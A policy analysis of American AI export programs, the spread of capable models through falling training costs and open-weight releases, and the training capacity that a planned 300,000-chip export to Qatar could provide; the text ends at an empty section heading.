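# Exporting AI technology and the spread of dangerous capabilities to more states, firms and groups

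## What adoption-first AI policy exports

Exporting artificial intelligence (AI) technology means selling or transferring across borders what people need to build and run AI systems: specialized chips, data centers, models, and related software and services. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer adjusts in training until the model does its tasks well. Training and running models takes processing power, or compute, which engineers measure in chips or in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. American firms dominate exports of the most capable chips. The US government has restricted their sale to China and other adversaries since 2022, and since 2025 it has also promoted the sale of these chips and American models to much of the rest of the world.

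Distinguishing diffusion from proliferation helps in judging how that campaign affects security. Diffusion is the spread of any AI technology, harmless or not, to more users. Proliferation is the spread of hazardous capabilities to actors who lacked them. A capability is hazardous if it allows an AI system to contribute materially to mass harm, chiefly through biological or chemical weapons or large cyberattacks. A ministry that buys an American translation service adds to diffusion. If a criminal group gains the means to shut down a country's hospitals from a new model, that is proliferation.

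### The case for selling and the case for holding back

An adoption-first strategy is a national AI policy that puts worldwide use of the country's chips, data centers and models ahead of keeping the most capable systems to itself. A frontier-first strategy puts a lead in the most capable systems, and control over who gets them, ahead of market share. Governments mix the two. For example, in *Executive Order 14320* (2025), President Donald Trump declared that the United States must both lead in the most capable AI systems and ensure that American AI technologies, standards and governance models "are adopted worldwide".

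The officials who run the export policy base their case for it on scale. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that "America's continued global leadership in AI depends on our ability to export our AI". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called America "the indispensable engine of secure, cutting-edge AI" for its partners and allies in the department's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

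Adoption-first policy rests on the claim that if export controls put enough hurdles in front of most of the world, those countries will buy from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent instead. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) recounts how the chip designer Nvidia and the software company Oracle made this argument against the Biden administration's controls. The argument concerns security as well as commerce, because a seller can attach conditions. The Emirati company G42 cut its ties to Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment to get Nvidia chips. A country that builds on Chinese hardware has no reason to accept such terms.

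The frontier-first case starts from what the strongest AI systems may become able to do. According to the Carnegie Endowment, if AI produces military breakthroughs, American officials want the United States and its closest partners to keep physical control of the means to develop and deploy it. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that chips are the natural place to exert that control. Algorithms and know-how spread easily, through published work and even talk at parties, while chips are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. One of her aims for American policy is keeping "the frontier of AI training in the United States and its closest allies". She would still sell partners everywhere plenty of compute below that level, because she thinks a purely restrictive policy would lose allies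 and strengthen a rival supply chain.

The strength of the argument about refused buyers depends on what China can deliver. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that Biden officials thought China could not yet export AI chips in quantity, because Huawei appeared to have no data center abroad running on its own advanced AI chips and China was still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones for itself. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, put Huawei one to two generations behind Nvidia. In November 2026 the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* described Huawei and other Chinese companies as expanding aggressively in Europe and Latin America, but gave no count of AI chips sold. Substitution by Chinese chips was thus still a forecast in early 2025, though it has probably come closer since. Chinese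 models are already available for anyone with an internet connection to download.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, objects that restriction delays only those who have no other route to a comparable model. An actor may steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, wait for a foreign release, or use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. If each route succeeds at a constant yearly rate, independently of the others, the expected wait in years is one divided by the sum of the rates. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a combined rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years, while scattered defenders have a combined rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. Closing a route that contributes 0.15 to the adversaries' rate would lengthen their wait by about ten weeks, to 1.25 years. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring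 them, and restriction can still be the better choice in the model where casual misuse or irreversible harm weighs heavily. But the model shows why an export control has to be judged against every other route.

### The American record since January 2025

A week before it left office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, which came closer to a global frontier-first policy than anything before it. Officials sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, kept nearly unrestricted access to American chips. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under arms embargo remained cut off. Most of the world, including India, Poland, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, was in the middle tier, with a cap that CSIS calculates as the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips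 per country through 2027, worth roughly $1.25 billion.

Companies could get more chips by accepting security terms. With a special authorization, a firm headquartered in a middle-tier country could acquire up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. To qualify, it had to meet security standards and show that it was phasing out Chinese suppliers. American cloud companies could get standing permission to build in most countries as long as they kept at least half their compute in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Officials feared diversion, in which exported chips, or remote access to them, pass to a user the exporting state meant to exclude. CSIS reads the ceilings as an admission that officials could not monitor every data center and preferred fewer spare chips in circulation.

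The rule also covered model weights, but only those that a company keeps private and that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a threshold no model had then reached. CSIS puts GPT-4 and its contemporaries at about 10²⁵. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter and which their developers cannot recall, and the threshold would rise automatically as these models improved. So even this policy, which Oracle called the most destructive ever to hit its industry, left one main channel of proliferation unrestricted.

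CSIS doubted that the middle tier would accept the arrangement. Its analysts expected these governments to seek a place in the top tier. They also thought others had overlooked the possibility that a group of middle-tier countries might together build a modest AI industry, reducing Washington's control over them without aligning them with Beijing. These predictions were never tested because the rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Controls on China stayed in place. The formal rescission came only in November 2026, as part of a new rule on remote access to chips, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote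 Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

The replacement took shape in July 2025, when the White House issued its AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14320. IAPS's *Promoting the Stack* quotes the plan's call for the Commerce Department to gather export packages from groups of companies, and for bodies such as the Export-Import Bank and the US International Development Finance Corporation to help close deals that meet American security requirements. The result was the American AI Exports Program. It is now called the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for Super Intelligence, the term that US government documents use under Executive Order 14434 for artificial intelligence of any level of ability.

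The terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A consortium, with an American company as its "anchor", must be able to supply all five layers of what the government calls the full stack, even if a given customer buys fewer:

- hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services;
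- data pipelines and labeling systems;
- AI models and systems;
- security for those models and systems;
- applications for particular fields, such as healthcare, agriculture or defense.

The department presumes that a package meets its content test if American content makes up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. A model's owner must generally be at least 51 percent American. An open-weight model from elsewhere can qualify if an American firm deploys, secures, supports and fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data at a small fraction of the original cost). Models from companies in "countries of concern", the legal category for China and other rivals, cannot qualify.

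Designated consortia get a place on a menu that American commercial diplomats show to foreign buyers. They may also get introductions to foreign governments, priority in export license reviews, and referrals to federal lenders. Applicants can ask for loans, guarantees, equity investment or political risk insurance. The department promises none of these. Designation does not guarantee an export license, and the controls on chips still apply to every sale.

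The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department designated 33 consortia. The Free Press Journal counted 19 different anchor companies among them, including Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks. A second application route, opening on 30 November, lets companies form a group for a single foreign deal and supply only the layers that deal needs.

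The number of selected groups, 33, is a poor measure of how much capability is transferred, because packages differ in what the buyer keeps. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*, describes Salesforce's offer as AI agents that run on the company's own cloud architecture. That is close to a hosted model, which customers use over a network while the provider keeps the parameters and can cut off access. The program's terms also allow a package of servers and an open-weight model, and the buyer would keep both.

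The program may also have little effect on which exports happen. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) urges the administration to use it as economic statecraft and warns against approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. If the program mainly approves such deals, it adds little to American influence and, by the same reasoning, little to proliferation. The effects worth studying are then those of the exports themselves, with or without a government label.

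### China's open models

China competes for the same users with open models, which need no shipment or export license. CSIS describes the United States as building a walled garden while China, through the AI company DeepSeek and other initiatives, "positions itself as the patron of open-source development", and it calls China the most prolific contributor to that development. CSIS's evidence is what Chinese firms have released. Firms have commercial reasons to give models away, so how far Beijing directs the effort can only be inferred, though users abroad can get the models either way.

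CSIS expected the AI Diffusion Rule to help this strategy. The rule restricted exports of the weights of models trained on controlled American hardware unless the developer published them. This gave middle-tier countries a reason to build on open models, an area where Chinese developers are strong. Washington has since kept Chinese models out of its export packages and warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips may violate American export rules. Neither step prevents developers in countries such as Indonesia or Brazil from downloading Chinese models.

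This complicates the adoption-first argument about control. When a customer chooses an American hosted service instead of a Chinese open-weight model, an American company can monitor that customer and cut off access. Selling an American open-weight package may bring influence and revenue, but nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

### A ladder of actors

"Access to AI" covers different things, and an export policy can widen one kind of access without affecting another. The six positions below recur throughout. Their entries on chips, money and skill are order-of-magnitude estimates.

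| Actor | Chips | Money | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hosted user**: uses a model that a provider runs | None | A subscription or usage fees | Writing clear requests |
| **Runner**: downloads and runs an open-weight model | One good computer for a small model, a rack of servers for the largest | The price or rent of the machines | System administration |
| **Fine-tuner**: trains an open-weight model further | A few chips, often for rent | A small fraction of the original training cost | Working knowledge of machine learning, and suitable data |
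| **Distiller**: trains a model on a stronger one's outputs | Enough for a training run, but far fewer than the stronger model took | Fees for a great many queries, plus the training run | A machine-learning team |
| **Follower**: trains its own model behind the frontier | Thousands or more | Millions of dollars upward, falling each year for a given ability | An experienced team able to run a large cluster |
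| **Frontier developer**: trains a model among the most capable | Tens of thousands of the newest chips or more | Hundreds of millions to billions of dollars | Leading researchers and engineers, and room for failed experiments |

Control drops most sharply when users run a model themselves instead of using a hosted one. A hosting provider can monitor for misuse and close accounts. No provider has that control over people who run the model themselves, and Commey assumes that sophisticated users can remove the developer's safeguards, though these may still deter casual misuse. For a very large open-weight model such as Kimi K3, Commey notes, effective access begins when the actor also has the hardware and other resources needed to use it. This is one way chip exports and open models reinforce each other, since a country may have the weights for months but be unable to run them at scale until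 the servers arrive.

Users of a hosted model can distill it by training another model on its outputs. DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two models performed about equally well. Egan reports that DeepSeek is widely believed to have drawn on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps by training on o1's outputs. If so, hosted access, which gives users the least capability of their own, helped one of them gain much more. The time between the two releases is an example of the frontier lag, the time between the first model with a given ability and the first open-weight or rival model that matches it.

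Followers benefit because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Egan cites research that it halves about every eight months, so a model two years behind the frontier should take about an eighth of the compute it first required. Frontier costs, by contrast, climb from tens of millions of dollars early in the 2020s to tens of billions by the early 2030s in a projection she reproduces.

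Exported chips matter most to these upper rungs. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed a middle-tier country about 50,000 H100s, each of which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. By rough arithmetic, a country that put them all into one cluster and got a third of peak speed would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. CSIS says the rule was meant to keep such countries a generation behind that level. On paper, the allowance was still large enough to reach it, and the main obstacles would have been bringing the chips, power and engineers together in one project.

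An actor on a lower rung can be more dangerous than one on a higher rung. A fine-tuner who starts from a strong open-weight model may have a far more capable model than a follower who has spent heavily to train a mediocre one.

Whether exports of AI make catastrophe more likely depends on three questions of fact:

1. Do exports move actors up the ladder, or do they mostly add hosted users and supply buyers who would have found the chips elsewhere?
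2. Do the upper rungs bring hazardous capability? Researchers test this by measuring uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the tools already available.
3. Does risk rise with the number of actors who hold such a capability, and if so, how steeply?

The amount of AI technology a country imports can be a poor guide to the dangerous capabilities it gains. A country may fill its data centers with American chips and use them only for customer service, while a hazardous model may be downloaded in a hundred countries without an export license.

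## How many actors can train or adapt a capable model

Cheaper training lets more actors train or adapt capable models even when no government exports anything. Any estimate of what exports add has to start from that background rate, and researchers' estimates of the rate differ by more than a factor of ten. Far fewer developers have trained a capable model than falling prices alone would suggest.

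### What cheaper training does for small and large spenders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two consequences of cheaper training. It models performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Over time, better hardware raises f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Each year, this lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the access effect) and increases the performance a given budget can buy (the performance effect).

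As training gets cheaper, more actors can build a model with a given capability. If a capability appears once performance passes a certain threshold, a large investor reaches it first, followed by a company with a moderate budget and later by an individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that nobody else has. Costs can fall quickly. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

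In this model, a hazardous capability appears first among a few large developers and then spreads to many small ones. The model assumes constant budgets, equal access to new methods, and actors who use only AI models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions. Leaders raise their budgets every year and keep their best algorithms secret, which lengthens their lead. But an actor that downloads or steals a model avoids the cost of training it.

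Leaders can use their stronger models for defense, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works against every danger. A very good protein model, for example, may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

### How fast the cost falls

The most quoted estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which measured how much less data and model size developers needed each year to reach the same error in predicting text. It found that the compute required falls about threefold a year, which is the halving every eight months that Egan cited. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) gives the 95 percent confidence interval for the halving time as 5.3 to 13 months, or roughly 2 to 5 times a year. The data behind the estimate run from 2012 to 2023 and cover mainly pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which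 a model learns to predict text.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. It combines scores on 38 benchmarks into one capability number C for each model and fits C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute. The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute when the recipe stays the same, and the intercept b measures the quality of the recipe. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models k averaged 0.168, and among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives the sixfold figure as e^(0.297/0.168). The estimate is sensitive to k, which was fitted to only four models in each generation. The Llama 2 slope gives fourfold, the Llama 3.1 slope gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

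*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest of the serious estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. The paper, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, covers only models that set a new record for reaching some ability with little compute. For each level of ability between 2023 and 2025, its author fitted a line through those models. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. The author forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

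These figures measure different things. MIRI's follows the most economical developers and includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. Of the three, it is the most relevant to who can catch up, but also the noisiest, because each line passes through only a handful of points. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work, reviews the field in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI training. He reports an argument that his earlier figure could be up to nine times too fast, because it assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. His best guess is still tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

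Ho also points out that some algorithmic gains grow with the size of the training run. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. These runs were tiny, and it is uncertain whether the pattern holds at useful scales. If it does, followers with small budgets would save proportionally less compute from these gains than developers running larger training runs.

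Much of the fall in the cost of training a capable model probably comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. Training on that text is a form of distillation, and it depends on somebody selling access to the stronger model. Anyone who projects future costs from past trends is assuming that such access will continue.

### The rising price of the frontier

The cost of training the most advanced models, by contrast, has risen. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that each one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and that spending on the largest training runs grows by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, the top budget grows about 33-fold in four years. An actor that spends the same amount every year gets better models but falls further behind the leaders.

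This affects Chinese developers and makers of open models most. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho calculates that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese firms MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. He considers three ways poorer firms might compensate. Inventing better algorithms favors richer firms, since experiments also take compute. Copying published or leaked ideas helps both groups. Distillation favors the poorer firms, and Ho guesses that it reduces the compute they need severalfold, though less than tenfold if they want the full range of abilities.

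Distilled models also lose more of the original's ability as they get smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1 percent, and one with 7 billion scores 49.1 percent. The loss is much smaller on a mathematics benchmark, where the 7-billion-parameter model scores 92.8 percent and DeepSeek-R1 scores 97.3 percent. A narrow ability is thus much easier to copy than a broad one, which matters if the narrow ability is hazardous.

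### Who has done it

Counts of actual models are a check on all these rates. Epoch AI's *Over 30 AI models have been trained at the scale of GPT-4* (2025) lists 33 publicly disclosed models with an estimated training compute of at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch could not rule out 22 others. Sorting the 33 by developer gives twelve organizations in four countries:

| Country | Developers | Models |
|---|---|---|
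| United States | Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 26 |
| China | ByteDance, Huawei, Zhipu AI | 4 |
| France | Mistral AI | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco | 1 |

The list stops at mid-2025, and many entries are guesses. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch often inferred compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tests this method on models with known compute, the estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

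Far more models pass a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, with 94 more that probably qualify. In a later count, American developers had made over half of these models and Chinese developers a quarter. Developers in the European Union had made 45 and those in the United Kingdom 41.

Counting capable developers by how much compute they used misses those that reached the same capability with less. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, used about a sixth of the compute and scores 133. Because DeepSeek-V3 scores higher, the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of at least about 2.8 a year over that period. Moonshot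 AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scores 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all passed GPT-4's score with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding them to the twelve gives fifteen developers that have either trained at GPT-4's scale or beaten its score: seven American, six Chinese, one French and one Saudi. This count would leave out secret military projects and models with too few public scores. It is still small for spring 2026, three years after GPT-4's release.

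### The lag of models that anyone can download

Most actors who want a capable model will download one instead of training it, so the lag between open-weight models and the frontier matters more to them than the price of compute. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, puts the average lag at four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Epoch's earlier figure, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

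Their test favors open models, since it counts one as matching a closed model if it scores higher in only 5 percent of resampled scores. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. They expect the real gap to be larger, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers sometimes withhold their strongest systems. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. A range of four to eight months seems fair for general ability. For cyber tasks, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months.

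Open-weight models can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much weaker than the best of them. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models in June 2026 on the Artificial Analysis index, another composite of benchmarks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as a closed model only 3.4 months older, while the best closed model at the time scored 60.

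Chinese firms lead among open-weight developers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) says that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay Anthropic for. It adds that nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work a year and a half earlier. Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish strong models. Google and OpenAI have released open-weight models too, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with an ECI score of 141, trails the best Chinese releases. Developers elsewhere have also published weights, including Mistral in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

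Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But its 2.8 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, and running the model would take more memory still.

Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year. Anyone with such a chip and some training in machine learning can therefore adapt a model about as capable as the best models of a year earlier. Epoch doesn't count fine-tuned versions, so the size of this group is unknown, but it must be many times larger than the fifteen developers.

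How many actors can adapt a capable model depends largely on whether a few companies publish their weights. Ho notes that Meta promoted open release in 2024 and then moved toward closed models, that Alibaba has shown signs of doing the same, and that Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek's success. If the leading Chinese firms stopped publishing weights, fewer actors would be able to adapt models only months behind the frontier.

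### A worked example

A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the size of GPT-4's, would take an H100 running at a third of its peak speed some 17 million hours. At an assumed rent of $2.40 an hour, that costs $40 million. If the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold a year, after four years it is 81 times lower, at about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If it falls sixfold a year, it is about 1,300 times lower, at 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The $40 million estimate assumes fixed hardware prices, but Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of performance per dollar about every two years, which would cut the cost of each run by another factor of four over the four years.

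When a training run gets cheaper, the number of actors who can newly afford it depends on how budgets are distributed. Suppose ten actors can afford the run at first, and the number able to spend at least B dollars is proportional to 1/B^α. If α = 1, which roughly matches the distribution of company sizes, a tenfold drop in cost raises the number from 10 to 100. If α = 0.5, large budgets are relatively more common, and the same drop raises it only to about 32.

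| Yearly fall in compute | Cost after four years | Actors, α = 0.5 | Actors, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $2.5 million | 40 | 160 |
| 3 times | $490,000 | 90 | 810 |
| 6 times | $31,000 | 360 | 13,000 |
| 10 times | $4,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The estimate changes by a factor of 2,500 between the gentlest and steepest rows of the table, so no policy should rest on a single cell. In the lower rows, compute would no longer be the obstacle, since many university departments could afford $31,000.

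Three years of threefold savings should already have produced between about 50 and 270 actors able to train a capable model, but Epoch's data show only fifteen developers. One reason is that the final training run is only part of the cost. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend more on experiments than on final training, and engineers who can keep a large cluster running are scarce. The larger reason is probably that actors who want GPT-4's ability don't need to train a model, because they can download better ones for free. Falling costs matter most for abilities that nobody has released, or for developers who want a model without anyone else's safeguards and have not found a suitable one to modify.

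### Hazards that a compute count misses

Gupta and Reddie (2026) think this way of counting is mistaken. Their paper, *The LLM Mirage*, is named for the assumption that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute that went into it. In one of their examples, Ukrainian forces use models with only millions of parameters on small onboard computers about 14 times less powerful than a modern data-center chip. In another, a Chinese dataset called *Zhousidun* is meant for training a model to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither kind of model needs a large cluster, and no compute threshold would cover either of them.

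These cases show that AI trained with little compute can be useful in war, but they are weaker evidence that it can cause mass harm. A drone that finds its own target strengthens an army that already has drones, and Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponization includes anything that creates an "asymmetric advantage in conflict". Biology supports their case better. Pilz and colleagues observe that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and that similar tools for predicting how viruses interact with their hosts could help in making weapons. Epoch looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none, so a regulator who used that threshold to find dangerous biological models would miss any that exist.

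Capable general-purpose models can also fall below regulatory thresholds for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the AI Diffusion Rule set its threshold for model weights at 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 each took less than 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and all three are far stronger than GPT-4. Kembery reports an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years, so that by 2029 matching the best models of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. The models below a fixed threshold therefore become more capable every year. Lowering the threshold would cover many harmless models, and Epoch AI warns that even an unchanged threshold will soon cover a large number of models.

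Among general models of the same age, those trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a hazardous ability that requires broad scientific reasoning would probably appear in those models first. But compute is not a reliable guide to what specialized tools can do, and the capability it indicates in general models changes over time. A count of large training runs therefore gives only a lower bound on the number of actors who could do harm with AI.

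### Falling cost and export policy

The rates above allow a rough comparison between exporting chips to an actor and leaving it to wait until training needs less compute. If the compute needed for an ability falls r-fold a year, giving an actor m times as many chips lets it train that ability ln m / ln r years sooner. Ten times the chips would bring the date forward by 25 months if the requirement falls threefold a year, 15 months at sixfold, and 9 months at MIRI's forecast of twentyfold. The faster the requirement falls, the less an export changes when a follower reaches a fixed ability. The comparison does not hold at the frontier, because the frontier also moves, and a lack of chips keeps an actor out for as long as the shortage lasts.

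China is the only large test of withholding chips, and the results are hard to interpret because the controls began in 2022 and the data contain no long period without them. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Ho suspects that the gap in compute has changed little and that this explains the steady lag, though he expects export controls to make it hard for China to close the gap over the next two or three years. Gupta and Reddie stress that Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1 were trained on chips that complied with the controls. On this evidence, the controls may have kept China from the frontier, but they did not stop Chinese firms from following behind it, and those firms now supply the rest of the world with open weights.

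The close allies are a second test. Britain, Japan, Germany, France and the others have had nearly unrestricted access to chips throughout, but only France has a developer on the list of fifteen. Access to chips was evidently not enough to produce developers at that scale; the other allies must have lacked money, engineers and a market for their models. Only one developer on the list, Aramco, comes from the large middle group of countries, whose access the export campaign was meant to widen.

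The export campaign is too recent to appear in Epoch's list, which ends in mid-2025, before the AI Action Plan. The first designated consortia date from November 2026. Epoch also records each developer's country and each model's compute but doesn't link either to an export license. Until someone connects these records to license data, the spread so far seems to come mostly from cheaper training and open release. Whether exported data centers will add to it depends on what the buyers can do with the machines.

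## What exported chips and data centers put in a host country's hands

Whether an exported chip gives a foreign government a new capability depends on who owns the machine, who holds its administrator passwords and where the models run. Most current deals take one or more of four forms.

| Arrangement | With the supplier's consent, the host can | Without it, the host can | Main restraints |
|---|---|---|---|
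| A foreign state company owns the chips | Train, fine-tune and run what the contract allows | Train and run almost anything once the machines work | Security terms, future deliveries, parts and updates, sanctions |
| An American cloud firm runs chips on the host's soil | Rent capacity and use the firm's models | Seize the site and try to run it without the firm's staff | The firm's passwords and software, loss of future supply |
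| A customer rents compute remotely | Train a model and keep its weights | Keep what it has already trained | Customer checks, account closure, license rules |
| A provider serves a model from American soil | Use the model within the provider's rules | Keep past outputs, including for distillation | Monitoring, account closure, license rules |

Governments and companies have kept most of the contracts private, so these entries are based on published rules, official summaries and how data centers work. An unpublished clause could change some of the entries.

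### Qatar's 300,000 chips

On 23 November 2026 the United States agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), up to 100,000 will go to QAI, Qatar's state AI company, and up to 200,000 to data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The department values the exports at tens of billions of dollars. The chip numbers are ceilings on what it will license, so they don't show how many chips will arrive or when. Qatar's state news agency gave no sites or timetable when the two governments signed their AI partnership, according to Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal*.

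QAI's share is the part that could turn Qatar into a developer of large models. The compute available for a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak the cluster achieves, times the length of the run. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 35 percent of peak speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, QAI's chips would give:

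100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is 13 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The same cluster could repeat GPT-4's training run in about a week, DeepSeek-V3's in a little over a day and Kimi K2.5's in under two days. Renting that many H100s for 90 days at $2.40 an hour would cost about $520 million, within the range Epoch gives for the most advanced models.

The Commerce Department did not name a chip type, and the choice of chip could change the result more than threefold. American regulators rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) lists approximate ratings of 15,832 for the H100 and H200, 36,000 for the B200 and 54,000 for the B300. If training speed rose in proportion to these ratings, 100,000 B200s would deliver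 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and the same number of B300s would deliver 9.3 × 10²⁶. The true gain is probably smaller, because part of the newest chips' rating comes from low-precision arithmetic that suits running models better than training them.

Qatar would still need to put the chips in one place, power them and hire people who can keep a training run of that size going. No Qatari developer is on Epoch's list of developers that have trained models at GPT-4's scale. The largest runs will also have grown by the time the last chips arrive. If spending on them keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, a cluster that could match a leading run in late 2026 would supply about a sixth of a leading run in late 2028.

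Running models takes less skill than training them. A state that owns the chips can, without asking anyone in the United States, download an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and run it at a scale that few other holders of the same file could afford. Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of 35 H100s, so 100,000 H100s could hold at most about 2,800 copies, and fewer in practice.

The announced restraints deal mainly with outsiders' access. The department mentions requirements on physical and remote access and on Know Your Customer checks, in which a data center verifies who its customers are and who owns them. These terms can keep a Chinese company from renting or taking QAI's chips. None of them, as described, limits what QAI itself trains. The full agreement may contain such a limit, but there is no public sign of one.

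Suppliers can also apply pressure by withholding replacement parts and software updates. But installed machines keep working on old software, and a 90-day training run could finish before a shortage of parts did much damage. Qatar would still have the resulting model whatever happened to the chips afterwards. Licensing exports in stages through 2028 probably restrains Qatar more, because a breach in the first year would put later deliveries at risk. That pressure weakens as the last deliveries arrive, unless Qatar also wants the next generation of chips.

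### How the Emirati and Saudi deals differ

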